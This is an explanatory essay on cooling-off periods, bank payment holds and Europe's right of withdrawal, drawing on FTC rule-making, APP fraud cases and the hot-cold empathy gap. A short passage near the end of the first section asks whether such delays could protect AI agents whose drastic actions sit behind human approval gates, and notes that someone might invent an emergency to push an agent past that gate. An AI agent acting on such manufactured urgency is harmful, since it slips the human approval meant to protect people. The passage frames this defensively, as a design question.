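# Cooling-off periods and payment delays as defenses against pressure, and as a model for AI agents

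## What a built-in delay is and how it can weaken pressure

A built-in delay is a waiting period that a law, a bank or a computer system places between a decision and the moment it becomes final. The best-known kind is the cooling-off period, a fixed time after signing during which a buyer may cancel without giving a reason. In Europe, this right to cancel is called the right of withdrawal. Another kind is the payment hold, in which a bank delays a transfer that a customer has ordered. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of rule-making, lists mandatory waiting periods among the policies governments use to change the timing of decisions, often with the stated aim of improving them. Many of these delays are a response to pressure tactics, which push people to decide before they can think, check or ask someone else.

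### A doorstep sale and a call from the bank

In 1971 Christian White, of the Public Interest Research Group, described a doorstep sale to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, by the law professor Jeff Sovern (2014), reprints his testimony. Some years earlier, a magazine salesman had knocked on White's door in Philadelphia and said that each subscription earned him points toward a college scholarship. White had learned to be polite, so he let the man in. He refused the offer twice, and each time the salesman restarted the pitch. White finally agreed because he saw no other way to get the man out of the house, and because the man assured him that he could cancel at any time.

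White read the contract carefully only once he was alone, and it did not match what he had heard. The company ignored his attempts to cancel, and when he said he would stop payment on his check, the company threatened his credit rating. Its office address turned out to be false. He was left with a long and expensive subscription to magazines he did not want.

This seller moved fast enough to get a signature before the buyer had read anything. Speed can also keep a buyer from doing simple arithmetic. One camera company's sales script, which Maryland's attorney general gave to Congress in 1968, opened with a price of $9.97 a year. Near the end, the salesman proposed paying $9.97 a month instead, so that fifteen years of payments fell due in fifteen months, and then asked what color album the customer would like. Richard Givens, another witness before the FTC, pointed out that a salesman could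 always claim that the "discount" would lapse if he had to come back.

The Florida television station WFTV reported the bank-impersonation case in *‘That was my nest egg’*. A caller who claimed to work for Fifth Third Bank told Carol Ann Moritz, a retired woman in Daytona Beach, that someone in Ohio was trying to get into her account. A "supervisor" then came on the line, got her card number and told her that federal investigators suspected the bank's own staff of fraud. A third scammer posed as an FBI agent and sent her an official-looking message about the investigation. They persuaded her to help trap the supposedly dishonest employees by wiring more than $135,000 to an account at another bank, on the pretext that she was buying a business. She learned the truth the next day. Her bank tried to recover the money as soon as she called, but the scammers had already moved it.

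Fraudsters depend on speed both before and after a transfer. Once the money arrives, they need to move it before anyone can freeze it. A spokesperson for the brokerage Charles Schwab, in KSL's *Caller ID said Charles Schwab*, said that they often move it almost immediately. Before the money leaves, they need to keep the victim away from other people. IBTimes UK's *Woman Loses $117K in Fake Wells Fargo Scam as Husband Enters Hospice* describes how a caller told Charlotte Tripp, of Washington State, to get to her bank at once. He stayed on the phone while she was in the branch and warned her not to alert the tellers, claiming they were in on the fraud. A sheriff's deputy on the case said that scammers create urgency to cut victims off from anyone who might intervene.

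Moritz's loss is an example of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into ordering the transfer themselves. *What are Authorised Push Payment scams?*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the criminal as posing as a genuine payee. Payment providers (banks and other firms that carry out transfers for customers) normally guard against strangers getting into an account, but in APP fraud the real customer gives the order. Authorization can also affect who bears the loss. Tripp said Wells Fargo held her liable for roughly $79,000 because she had authorized the transfers.

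According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, victims lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025. Criminals posing as police or bank staff took £55.5 million of that, in 6,016 cases. In most of these scams, the criminals tell the victim to move money to a "safe account", but UK Finance also lists the variant that caught Moritz, a supposed undercover operation against a corrupt branch.

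### Four ways a delay can help

The most familiar argument for waiting is that emotion subsides. Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, two scholars of law and economics whom Sovern quotes, say a cooling-off period works if the buyer's perception of risk returns to normal before the period ends. Perception can recover very quickly. William Van Noy, the Utah man in KSL's report, gave his login details and security codes to someone posing as a Schwab employee and suspected fraud seconds after the call ended. By the time he had run upstairs to his computer, $2,900 was gone. His case is not APP fraud, because the thief made the transfer.

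Van Noy recovered his judgment when the caller hung up, and White did when the salesman left. A waiting period doesn't give that relief if the salesman or fraudster keeps calling. Time alone also does little to change a settled false belief. UK Finance reports that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average, because the criminal builds up trust over a long period. Someone who has sent money nine times to a person they love isn't acting in a passing panic, and may be just as convinced after a three-day wait.

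A delay helps them only if they learn something during it. White needed only to read his contract. In the 1960s and 1970s, supporters of cooling-off laws also wanted buyers to have time to compare prices in shops, which they couldn't do while a salesman was in their living room. Moritz found out within a day, so a hold of a day or two on her transfer might have been enough. A short hold is less likely to help victims of investment scams. UK Finance notes that they typically take longer to recognize the fraud, so the hold can end before there is any sign of trouble.

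A warning also gives information, but not the time to use it. Financial Ombudsman Service's *Scammers told Parminder to move money from his bank account* gives an example in a case study written to explain the UK's reimbursement rules. Parminder is moving his money to a "safe account" on a caller's instructions when he sees a message that fraudsters impersonate other people. He clicks the green "Continue" button next to it. The Ombudsman objects that the message was too general, since the same one appeared with every payment. Warnings can still help. Cases of police and bank impersonation have fallen from 29,406 in 2021, and UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and messages during payment are the likely reason, though their effect can't be separated from others in the totals.

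Delay also gives a third party a chance to question the decision. A relative may ask about the encyclopedia, or a colleague may telephone the chief executive whose email demanded an urgent transfer. Such impersonation of chief executives is rare in Britain, with 197 cases in 2025, but costs just over £28,000 per case. Fraudsters expect third parties to intervene and prepare the victim for it. Tripp's caller had made her suspect the tellers before she reached the counter, and Moritz had a cover story about buying a business. An outsider who only asks whether all is well will often hear that it is, so the check is most useful when the outsider has independent evidence, such as a report about the receiving account.

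The last of the four effects is on the person applying the pressure. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC that high-pressure tactics would lose their purpose once a decision had to make as much sense after reflection as during the pitch. If a wait reliably undoes hurried sales, sellers gain little by hurrying anyone, and even customers who never think of canceling benefit when sellers change their behavior. But this works only if enough buyers cancel, and Sovern leaves open how many are enough. Sellers and fraudsters can also switch to methods whose effect lasts longer than the wait, as romance scammers already do.

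### The hot-cold empathy gap

Nobody forced White or Moritz to decide on the spot, and either could in principle have asked for a day to think. The behavioral economist George Loewenstein's work on the hot-cold empathy gap helps explain why people so seldom do. The term means that people in one emotional state are poor at predicting what they will want or do in another. "Hot" states are states of arousal, such as fear, hunger, craving or embarrassment, and "cold" states are calm.

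*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews the experiments. In one, people at a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water and were randomly assigned to answer questions before or after exercising. Before exercise, 57% thought thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. Among those who had just exercised and were thirsty themselves, 88% did. When asked how they would feel in the hikers' place, 61% of the first group and 92% of the second said thirst would trouble them more. The hikers' situation was the same for both groups, so at least one group misjudged it, and the groups differed in how they happened to feel.

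Van Boven and colleagues propose that emotion has several effects at once. It draws attention to whatever arouses it, makes the event seem closer, affects how people interpret ambiguous facts, and inclines them to particular actions, such as escape in the case of fear. People have little insight into these effects as they happen. A woman who believes that thieves are emptying her account feels that moving the money is a sensible response to the facts.

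The gap runs in two directions. Calm people underestimate what pressure would do to them (the cold-to-hot direction). They are therefore likely to think they need no protection, which is a reason to doubt that many would sign up for a voluntary delay. People under pressure expect to go on wanting what they want now (the hot-to-cold direction). They therefore see no harm in signing a waiver, the protected person's agreement to give up the delay, and their signature is poor evidence of what they will think once the pressure has passed.

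Van Boven and colleagues note that there are fewer demonstrations of the hot-to-cold gap than of the cold-to-hot gap, but the case for cooling-off periods depends mainly on the hot-to-cold gap. They suspect the imbalance reflects researchers' interest in problems such as addiction, where cold-to-hot errors cause the harm. Their examples also concern thirst, craving and stage fright far more than sales talk, so applying them to a doorstep sale or a fraudulent call requires some inference.

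A delay that relies on people to reverse an agitated decision once they are calm has a further problem, because they may misjudge why they made it. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports that people who were not tired underestimated how much fatigue had affected past behavior, including their own, and that this error was hard to correct. If sales pressure works the same way, a buyer who has cooled off may conclude that she signed because she liked the encyclopedia. She would then let the cooling-off period lapse, and the sale would stand.

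### Five design questions

Delays differ in ways that decide which of these effects they can have, and five questions bring out the differences.

A delay can come before or after the act. If it comes after, the deal takes effect at once and the customer can undo it for a limited time. If it comes before, nothing takes effect until the waiting time has passed or a check is complete. White's seller was evasive but ran a business that a law could order to give refunds. Moritz's money was beyond reach within a day, so a right to cancel would not have helped her.

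A blanket delay applies to every transaction of a given type, while a triggered delay applies only when someone has grounds to suspect a particular transaction. A triggered delay spares honest customers the wait but offers no protection when nobody notices anything wrong.

Who can waive it? If the customer can, the seller or fraudster will make the waiver part of the script.

Who uses the time? It may be the person under pressure, who has to see the problem unaided, or an outsider with better information.

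A delay's default outcome is what happens if nobody acts before the waiting time ends. Someone who is ashamed, busy or still deceived will probably do nothing, so many people get the default outcome.

The table answers the five questions for a sale like White's and a transfer like Moritz's under two existing rules. The US rule, as the FTC summarizes it, gives buyers three business days to cancel door-to-door purchases of more than $25. The UK Government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* (October 2024) announced the British rule, which lets banks delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit of the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *New measures announced to “break the spell” of fraudsters* (2024) specifies whom the bank may contact during the delay. Neither rule protected the two victims, because White's sale came before the US rule and Moritz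 banked in Florida.

| Question | Doorstep sale, US three-day rule | Bank-impersonation transfer, UK payment hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after the act? | After: the contract binds at once, and the buyer can cancel it | Before: the money stays in the account |
| Who starts it? | The law, for every sale it covers (blanket) | The bank, on reasonable grounds to suspect fraud (triggered) |
| Who can waive it? | Nobody, where the seller made the approach | The customer alone cannot; the bank explains what would unblock the payment |
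| Who uses the time? | The buyer | The bank, which can contact the customer, the police and others |
| Outcome by default? | The sale stands | The bank must pay or refuse by the deadline |

The same five questions apply when an AI agent takes the action. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending messages, deleting data or making payments. Some of its possible actions are drastic, meaning hard to undo and serious for other people, such as erasing records or reporting someone to the police. A developer can put an approval gate in front of these actions, where each proposed action waits for a person to accept or reject it.

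Someone who wants an AI agent to take a drastic action can invent an emergency, much as the callers did with Moritz. Could a built-in delay stop this from working, and which of the four ways a delay can help would still work for an AI agent?

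## Doorstep selling and the first cooling-off laws, 1962 to 1973

The drafters of the first cooling-off laws also had to deal with invented emergencies. If buyers had three days to cancel, careful sellers would wait three days before starting work, and a family whose furnace had failed in January could not wait that long. An exception for emergencies would help that family, but a salesman could exploit it by convincing a customer that she had an emergency.

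### From the Molony report to the American states

The Federal Trade Commission's *Cooling-Off Period for Door-to-Door Sales* (1972), the notice that set out and explained the American rule, traced the idea to Britain's Molony committee on consumer protection, which reported in 1962. The committee proposed a cooling-off period for hire purchase, a form of credit in which the customer hires the goods, pays in installments and owns them only at the end. It argued, in a passage that Sovern reprints, that customers should have a full chance to understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and means.

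The committee called its own proposal "novel and not inherently attractive", because responsible adults would lose the freedom to make a binding bargain on the spot, and one party could cancel a deal that both had made. It also expected practical problems, since a salesman who had deceived the customer might also deceive the finance house, the company that put up the money, about the order of events and what the customer had done. A time limit is hard to enforce without reliable evidence of when it started, and the salesman usually handled the papers. Much of the detail in the later American rule deals with that evidence.

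Parliament took up the proposal in the Hire-Purchase Act 1964, and Michigan passed a cooling-off law in 1965. By October 1972 the FTC counted such laws in 33 states, the District of Columbia and at least seven cities, and in six Canadian provinces and two Australian states. The laws varied considerably. Pennsylvania gave buyers two days to cancel, for instance, and one state's law applied only to sales of $150 or more. Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a federal bill on doorstep sales in 1967, but it advanced no further than committee approval.

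### Truth in Lending: from a wait to a right to cancel

Congress did act on loans secured by a home. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 makes lenders disclose what credit costs. When the House considered the bill, Representative Cahill proposed that lenders make these disclosures at least three days before any deal that gave them a claim on the borrower's house. The House agreed without debate. Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced the wait with a right to cancel after signing. Sovern notes that they gave no reason for the change in their report.

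They had moved the delay from before signing to after it, which reversed the default outcome. Under Cahill's version, a borrower who did nothing during the delay would not have pledged the house. Under the Act, the borrower has already signed, and the house stays pledged unless the borrower sends a notice in time.

The borrower has until midnight of the third business day to cancel, counted from when the deal closes or when the lender delivers all the material disclosures, whichever is later. If the borrower cancels, the lender loses its claim on the house and must refund what it has received, and the borrower returns any property or its reasonable value. Congress exempted first mortgages used to buy a home, but the Act covers many sales of building work, because state law often gives contractors an automatic claim on a house they have worked on.

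The National Consumer Law Center went further than Cahill in a 1970 model law. A purchase away from the seller's premises would bind the buyer only if she later confirmed it in writing. Under the rule the FTC was drafting at the time, the sale would stand if she did nothing.

### The guest who will not leave

The FTC first imposed a three-day right to cancel in August 1969, in an order against a single sewing-machine company. In September 1970 it proposed a similar right for customers of doorstep sellers in general, and in March 1971 it held hearings on the proposal in Washington and Chicago.

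Many witnesses explained why it is harder to refuse a salesman in a living room than in a shop. A shopper can walk out. Richard Levin, a law student whose testimony Sovern quotes, pointed out that a householder who leaves by the back door still has a salesman in the living room. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council said that high-pressure salesmen exploited good manners by staying until they had worn down people who were embarrassed to ask them to leave. Kenan Heise, who edited a complaints column in a Chicago newspaper, had heard from readers who were frightened of the salesman and from others who were lonely and wanted somebody to talk to.

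One couple wrote to the FTC about a young man who arrived at 8:30 in the evening with an encyclopedia they had not planned to buy for several years. By 11:30 they were tired and had agreed to pay $500, and in the morning they blamed themselves.

A cooling-off period suits that couple well but does less for people who see the seller every week. The FTC described peddlers in poor city districts who visited regularly to collect payments, sometimes cashed their customers' welfare checks and tried to befriend the family. It doubted that the rule would do much about them without a continuing program of consumer education.

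Senator Moss claimed that high-pressure selling would lose its purpose if buyers could cancel. Wisconsin's Department of Justice agreed, expecting that many cancellations would discourage the practice. Richard Goodman, of the direct-selling company C.H. Stuart, disagreed. He said that reputable companies already let customers cancel, and that dishonest ones would accept the occasional cancellation and carry on as before. The disagreement depended on how many buyers would cancel.

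The FTC thought the rule's main virtue was that it gave consumers a remedy they could use themselves, since a buyer could cancel without a lawyer, a court or the seller's consent. It did not rely on Moss's argument, and it saw little likelihood that sellers would abandon high pressure completely.

The FTC cited reports from states that already had cooling-off laws as evidence that the remedy worked. The Maryland Consumers Association had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect in July 1970, and officials elsewhere reported steep falls in complaints. The FTC overstated this evidence when it wrote that the reports proved the remedy effective. Nobody had compared these states with states that had no such law, and a fall in complaints does not show that buyers were canceling.

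Sovern found contrary testimony in the same record. Michigan had one of the oldest laws, but of 800 complaints that McKaig's office received in a year, 68 concerned doorstep sales, and the buyer had asked to cancel within three business days in only seven of those. (The FTC's notice gives the doorstep share as about 68 percent, but McKaig had said 8.5 percent.) The village manager of Winnetka, Illinois, said that his state's law had done no good because people didn't know about it.

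### The sellers' objections

Doorstep sellers complained most often that the FTC was singling them out. They said that shops used high pressure too, but that shop customers would get no right to cancel. The FTC accepted that many shops used high pressure, but said this was no reason to leave doorstep sellers alone.

Others thought the rule insulted customers by treating them as weak and unable to decide for themselves. Some customers agreed, and signed printed petitions declaring that they were adults who did not need three days to make up their minds. This objection was close to Molony's first doubt. The hot-cold empathy gap is a reason to be careful with such declarations.

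Terrance Mitchell, who had run a direct-sales franchise, estimated that 97 percent of his customers were satisfied, but that about 60 percent would have canceled out of "buyers remorse" before they learned what the product was worth. If he was right, a cooling-off period may lead some people to cancel purchases they would have liked, because their enthusiasm wears off before they have used what they bought. But his figures were guesses about his own customers, and people who cannot get their money back have a reason to make the best of a purchase.

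Another company, Alsar Manufacturers, feared that buyers would show a salesman's contract to his competitors, get a better price and cancel. The FTC counted comparison shopping among the rule's benefits.

Sellers also predicted higher costs and trouble recruiting salesmen. The FTC replied that neither had happened in states with similar laws. The industry was divided, and Encyclopedia Britannica supported the proposal without reservation. Yet two of its salesmen had pasted "Special Delivery" stickers over the cooling-off clause in a contract, against company policy.

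The fears about cost faded. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995) reports that all ten organizations that commented in a review wanted to keep the rule. One was the Direct Selling Association, the sellers' trade body, which said the cost to sellers was minimal printing expenses. Iowa's Department of Justice commented that doorstep sellers still rarely offered to come back the next day, so the rule had not changed the basic method of selling.

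### The rule, step by step

The FTC published its cooling-off rule on October 26, 1972, and it took effect on June 7, 1974. A seller who breaks it commits an unfair or deceptive practice and may face enforcement proceedings. *The Rule*, the government's online text on eCFR, shows that the main requirements were still in force as of July 2026.

The FTC's rule covers consumer goods and services when the seller personally solicits the sale and the buyer agrees somewhere other than the seller's place of business. The FTC added leases and rentals because sellers in some states had begun leasing their goods to escape the cooling-off laws. The rule applies even if the buyer invited the seller. The record included a woman who had asked a salesman to call after seeing an advertisement for a cheap patio roof, which turned out to be bait.

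The rule also covers sales outside the home, because Betty Furness, who chaired New York's Consumer Protection Board, reported that her state's law covered only homes and that salesmen had moved into factories and shops. It applies, for example, to sellers who rent a hotel room or a hall for a day or two.

A sale falls outside the rule if the buyer first discussed the goods in the seller's store. *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule* (1975), an article about the rule's effect in Colorado, gives the example of someone who wants curtains. If she visits the shop, talks about fabrics and asks for a salesman to come and measure, she has no right to cancel under the rule, but she can cancel if she only telephones the shop and then signs at home.

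The FTC also left out sales made entirely by mail or telephone, sales that already carried the Truth in Lending right to cancel, and sales of real estate, insurance and securities. The securities industry had pointed out that three days to cancel would let investors speculate without risk, by keeping shares that rose and returning those that fell.

The first draft of the FTC's cooling-off rule covered sales of $10 or more. The FTC raised the minimum to $25, mainly to spare milkmen, laundrymen and others with regular routes. It reasoned that no salesman could make a living from long, high-pressure pitches for smaller sales. Congressman Fred Rooney, who had spent two years investigating magazine sales, wanted no minimum. By his figures, some 80 percent of magazine subscription sales were worth less than $25. Sellers cannot avoid the rule by splitting a sale into several small invoices, because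 it adds them together.

The minimum purchase covered by the rule stayed at $25 for four decades. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed raising it to $130 for all sales to account for inflation, but most commenters objected. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) kept the $25 minimum for sales at the buyer's home and set a $130 minimum for sales elsewhere, effective March 13, 2015. The agency had heard much more about pressure and deception in homes than about trouble at places such as farmers' markets. Because of inflation, the rule now covers much smaller home purchases, in real terms, than it did in 1972.

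When the buyer signs, the seller must tell her aloud that she can cancel. He must also give her a copy of the contract or a receipt, written in the language he used for the sales talk, with a notice of the right to cancel in bold type. On a contract, the notice must appear next to the space for her signature. The language requirement addresses cases like that of a Spanish-speaking couple who bought an encyclopedia by signing what someone had told them was a cancellation form.

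The seller must also give the buyer two copies of a separate cancellation form, already filled in with his name and address, the date of the sale and the last date for canceling, so she does not have to work out the deadline. She can send one copy and keep the other. The FTC took the words "for any reason" out of the contract notice because it feared buyers would think they needed a reason to cancel.

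The buyer must cancel in writing. The FTC's first draft also let her cancel by telephone, but witnesses warned that sellers would deny receiving the call. Ron Fritsch, a legal-aid lawyer in Chicago, thought it "utterly hopeless" to expect many poor customers to write and mail a notice. The FTC chose written notice, which left proof but was harder to use.

The buyer has until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel, and a notice mailed by then is in time. Business days include Saturdays but not Sundays or federal holidays. Someone who signs on a Friday can cancel until the end of Tuesday if no holiday falls in between.

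Within ten business days of receiving the buyer's cancellation notice, the seller must refund all payments, return anything the buyer traded in and cancel any promissory note she signed. Sellers had asked to pay the trade-in value stated in the contract instead of returning the goods. Consumer representatives objected that a salesman could write in a value so low that the buyer would not dare to cancel.

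The buyer must make the goods available at her home, in substantially the same condition as when she received them. She may keep them if the seller does not collect them within 20 days. An amendment of November 1973 clarified her obligations, and the form now states that she remains bound by the contract if she fails to make the goods available.

The seller may not pass the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight of the fifth business day. That leaves two business days for a last-minute cancellation to arrive before a third party can claim the money.

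A seller who delivers before the cancellation period ends risks having the buyer cancel, and the FTC advised sellers to wait. Waiting makes the doorstep sale more like a delay before the act, because the contract exists but the goods have not changed hands. But, as Senator Moss pointed out, a buyer whose goods arrive after the third day cannot inspect them while she can still cancel.

### The emergency exception

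The seller may not put a waiver of the right to cancel into the contract or receipt, or offer his own guarantee in place of that right. Mary Kay Cosmetics told the FTC in 1972 that its customers could return anything at any time, even after using it, and that a three-day notice would only confuse them. The FTC replied that if a guarantee could replace the right, every seller would claim to have one, and officials would have to find out which sellers honored theirs. When the Direct Selling Association raised the issue again, the FTC answered in 2015 that without a fixed minimum the right to cancel could become negotiable during a high-pressure sale.

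The first draft of the rule had no exception for emergencies. Regulation Z, the Federal Reserve's rules under the Truth in Lending Act, already had one, and a committee of direct sellers proposed a version modeled on it to the FTC. Some consumer witnesses feared that unscrupulous sellers would use any exception to get around the rule. The FTC agreed that one was needed but decided that the sellers' version required more safeguards.

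Under the final text, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) repeats, an emergency sale is exempt from the rule only if the buyer made the first contact and needs the goods or services for a "bona fide immediate personal emergency". She must also give the seller a separate statement, dated, signed and in her own handwriting, that describes the situation and expressly acknowledges and waives her right to cancel within three business days.

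The requirement that the customer make the first contact does most to stop a seller from inventing an emergency. A stranger who knocks, asks to look at the furnace and says it could explode tonight cannot use the exception, however frightened the householder is and whatever she signs. Who approached whom is much easier to establish afterward than what the seller said or whether she believed him. A false advertisement could still lead a customer to call, so the other conditions matter too.

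The emergency must be real, immediate and the buyer's own, so a discount that ends tonight does not qualify, and neither does a salesman's need to meet his quota. The words "bona fide" also let an official or a judge check whether the emergency was real, so a signed statement describing a gas leak does not help the seller if there was no leak.

A salesman can slip a printed waiver into a stack of papers, but he can't easily get a buyer to write out a statement describing an emergency without her noticing. Writing it takes a few minutes, and a buyer who has to describe the emergency in her own words may find that she can't. She also has to state that she has a right to cancel, so the seller can't rely on her not knowing about it. An investigator can check the date and description against the facts, which partly addresses Molony's worry about salesmen who lie about the order of events.

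A handwritten statement is still a weak defense against a salesman who dictates it. The National Pest Control Association, which opposed the FTC's requirement for such a statement, complained of the cost of guiding an average customer "through the writing of such a document". A dishonest seller could give the same guidance. The association proposed a printed form on which the serviceman would describe the emergency himself, although he had the strongest reason to invent one. The FTC kept the handwritten statement.

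Pest controllers said they had given up on the exception because it had no practical use. Television repairers had a related difficulty, since a broken set is hardly an emergency but its owner does not want to wait three days either. The FTC wrote a separate exclusion for such cases, which applies when the buyer contacts the seller and specifically asks for repair or maintenance of her personal property. This exclusion requires no statement. European law later added its own exception for urgent repairs.

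The FTC kept this exclusion narrow so that sellers could not use a small repair to lead into a large sale. It covers the work the buyer asked for and the replacement parts it requires. If the repairman also sells her a new appliance or a yearly service contract, she can cancel that sale. The ordinary rule still applies to work on the house itself, such as roofing, siding or a driveway, and to a replacement furnace, unless the furnace buyer meets all the conditions for an emergency. The FTC noted that deception was widespread in these trades and cited its case against the Holland Furnace Company as an example.

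All these safeguards assume that the seller invents the emergency. Carol Ann Moritz went to her own bank with a story that her callers had given her. If a similar caller frightened a householder into telephoning an honest tradesman, she would have made the first contact herself and could sincerely describe the danger in her own handwriting. Only the requirement that the emergency be real would still protect her, and the tradesman would have to check the facts to discover that the emergency was false.

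## Europe's right of withdrawal, 1985 to 2026

The *Council Directive of 20 December 1985 to protect the consumer* (1985), Europe's first doorstep law, covered sales made during a visit to the customer's home or workplace, or on an excursion organized by the seller. It excluded visits the customer had expressly requested, so it gave no protection to a householder who telephoned a tradesman about a false emergency. But a customer who called a plumber about a tap and also bought a water softener from him could cancel the softener if, when she called, she did not know or could not reasonably have known that he sold them.

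The exclusion rested on the presumption that a customer who had sent for the seller would not be surprised by the offer. According to the directive's preamble, when a contract is made away from the seller's premises, the seller has usually started the negotiations, so the consumer is unprepared and often can't compare the offer with others. The preamble calls this the "surprise element".

Everyone else got at least seven days to cancel from the day they received written notice of the right, and a cancellation posted within that time was valid. Consumers could not waive the right. The directive set only a minimum, so national governments could protect consumers further or ban doorstep selling. Max-EuP 2012's *Doorstep Selling*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that Germany extended the protection to people who signed later, at the seller's premises or in front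 of a notary, while still under the effect of the surprise.

### From surprise to unseen goods

In 1997 a second directive gave consumers a right to withdraw from purchases made at a distance, such as by mail or telephone. Its preamble gave a new reason for the right, that consumers can't see the product or find out what a service is like before they agree to the contract. This reason applies even to someone who orders a lamp from a catalog after thinking about it for a week with no salesman present.

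The consumer had seven working days to withdraw. According to a European Parliament summary, the supplier had to refund her within 30 days and could charge her only the direct cost of returning the goods. The drafters limited her costs because high costs would have kept consumers from using the right.

The new reason required the period to start at a different time. A doorstep buyer mainly needs the salesman to leave, so her period can start when she signs. The lamp buyer learns nothing new until the parcel arrives, so a period that ended before then would be useless to her. Her returning the lamp is also weak evidence of how the seller behaved, since he may have described the lamp honestly and she may just dislike its color in her living room.

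In 2011 the European Union replaced both directives with one that gives doorstep and distance buyers the same right of withdrawal, although only doorstep buyers are likely to have faced a salesman in person.

### How the 2011 right works

*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), in EUR-Lex's consolidated text with amendments up to May 2022, lets consumers withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The right now covers home visits that the consumer requested, with exceptions. It also covers someone whom a seller approaches in the street and immediately takes to his shop to sign. The directive excludes contracts for financial services, real estate, healthcare and gambling, among others, and lets national governments exempt doorstep sales of up to €50.

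For goods, the 14 days start on the day the consumer, or someone she has named, takes possession of them. If one order arrives in several parcels, they start when the last parcel arrives. For regular deliveries over a fixed period, such as a monthly box, they start with the first delivery. For services, they start on the day of the contract, so a consumer who signs up for cleaning may have only a few days left to withdraw after the cleaner's first visit.

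If a seller doesn't tell the consumer about the right of withdrawal, she gets another 12 months to use it. Suppose a coat arrives on March 1. She can normally withdraw until March 15, but if the seller hasn't told her about the right, she has until March 15 of the following year. If the seller tells her on June 1, she has 14 days from then, until June 15. The extension gives sellers a reason to inform consumers, but a consumer who has never heard of the right won't know she has extra time.

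The consumer can withdraw by using a standard form or making any other clear statement, and she has to send it before the deadline. Unlike the American rule, the European one doesn't require written notice, but she has to prove that she withdrew, so a telephone call is risky.

The seller must refund the buyer within 14 days of learning of her decision to withdraw, including the cost of standard delivery but not any extra she paid for express delivery. He may withhold the refund until he receives the goods or she proves she has sent them. She has 14 days to send them back and pays the postage, unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to tell her that she would have to. If he left goods at her home during a doorstep sale and they are too bulky to post, he must collect them at his own expense.

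A buyer may handle the goods enough to establish their "nature, characteristics and functioning". If she does more than that and they lose value, she owes the seller for the loss. Trying on a coat at home should cost her nothing, but she may have to pay a lot if she wears it for a week in the rain. A seller who didn't tell her about the right of withdrawal can't claim for any loss of value.

Most of the exceptions protect sellers from returns they could not resell or from buyers who would use the right to speculate. Buyers have no right to withdraw from purchases of made-to-measure goods, food that spoils quickly, or software and recordings they have unsealed. They also have no right to withdraw from purchases of goods whose price follows the financial markets, or from hotel, rental car and leisure bookings for a particular date.

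The exceptions for services and digital content work more like waivers. A consumer who wants a service to start within the 14 days has to request this expressly and acknowledge that she will lose the right to withdraw once the work is complete. If she withdraws partway through, she pays for the share of the work already done. With digital content, such as a streamed film, she loses the right as soon as supply begins if she has consented and acknowledged the loss, and the seller has confirmed this.

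A pushy contractor can exploit the exception for services. He gets a householder to sign a request for an immediate start and paves her driveway the next day, and her right to withdraw ends when he finishes. The uniform right had proved too weak for some of the doorstep sales it was originally meant to cover, so a 2019 amendment lets national governments remove this exception for unsolicited home visits, along with the one for made-to-measure goods. They may also extend the withdrawal period for such visits from 14 days to 30 to protect against aggressive or misleading selling.

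The European right usually provides a delay after the consumer has agreed to buy. The contract binds her at once, and national law may not forbid the parties to carry it out during the 14 days, though countries that already banned doorstep sellers from collecting payment in that time could keep their bans. For telephone sales, a government may provide that the consumer is bound only after she has signed the offer or agreed in writing. Under such a rule, there is no sale if she does nothing after the call, which is what the National Consumer Law Center wanted for American doorstep sales in 1970.

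### The exception for urgent repairs

The 2011 directive no longer excluded all visits that customers had requested, so it needed a rule for emergencies such as burst pipes. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the consumer has no right of withdrawal where she has "specifically requested a visit from the trader" for urgent repairs or maintenance. She can still withdraw from any additional services she did not specifically request, and from any goods other than replacement parts necessarily used in the work.

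If a tradesman who comes to fix a leak persuades the householder that her boiler is about to explode and sells her a new one, she has 14 days to withdraw from that purchase. The American exclusion for repairs has a similar limit, but it covers only personal property, while the European exception can also apply to work on the house itself.

A dishonest tradesman could get around the limit by inventing the emergency before his visit. For example, a householder calls a drain company she found online about a slow sink. The man who answers tells her that sewage could come up through the floor that night and that she needs the pipe relined. Frightened, she asks him to come and do it. She has now specifically requested a visit for the most expensive job he offers, which he will describe as urgent. If he had waited until he was in her kitchen to suggest relining, she could have withdrawn from that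 part of the work.

He might even manage it after he has arrived. If he inspects the sink, warns her about the pipe and leaves until she calls him back, then on paper she requested the second visit.

A court could reject both tricks, because the exception applies only to repairs that really are urgent. But the directive's list of definitions does not include "urgent", and the consumer would probably have to argue about whether the repair qualified after paying for it. The European exception also applies automatically, without the handwritten statement and waiver that the American emergency exception requires.

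The trader must still tell her, before she is bound, that she will have no right of withdrawal. He normally has to do so on paper or in another form she can keep. For repairs costing up to €200 that he carries out immediately, he can tell her orally if she expressly agrees, unless her country has opted out of this simpler procedure. If there is a dispute, he has to prove that he informed her, but that proof would not show whether the pipe was really about to burst.

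### The online withdrawal function of 2026

A consumer could sign an online contract with one click and then spend much longer trying to leave it. *EU consumer protection law update*, by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, describes people having to search for forms, draft emails or navigate customer support. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which deals mainly with financial services sold at a distance, therefore added a duty for online sellers in general.

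Since June 19, 2026, online sellers have had to offer a withdrawal function on the website or app where the consumer made the contract. The function must be easy to find, and consumers can still withdraw by form or email if they prefer, according to *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* by ECC Finland, the Finnish member of a European network of consumer advice centers. *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, by the lawyer Stéphanie De Smedt, describes a clearly labeled button and a two-step process in which the consumer first gives the details that identify her and the contract, then confirms that she wants to withdraw.

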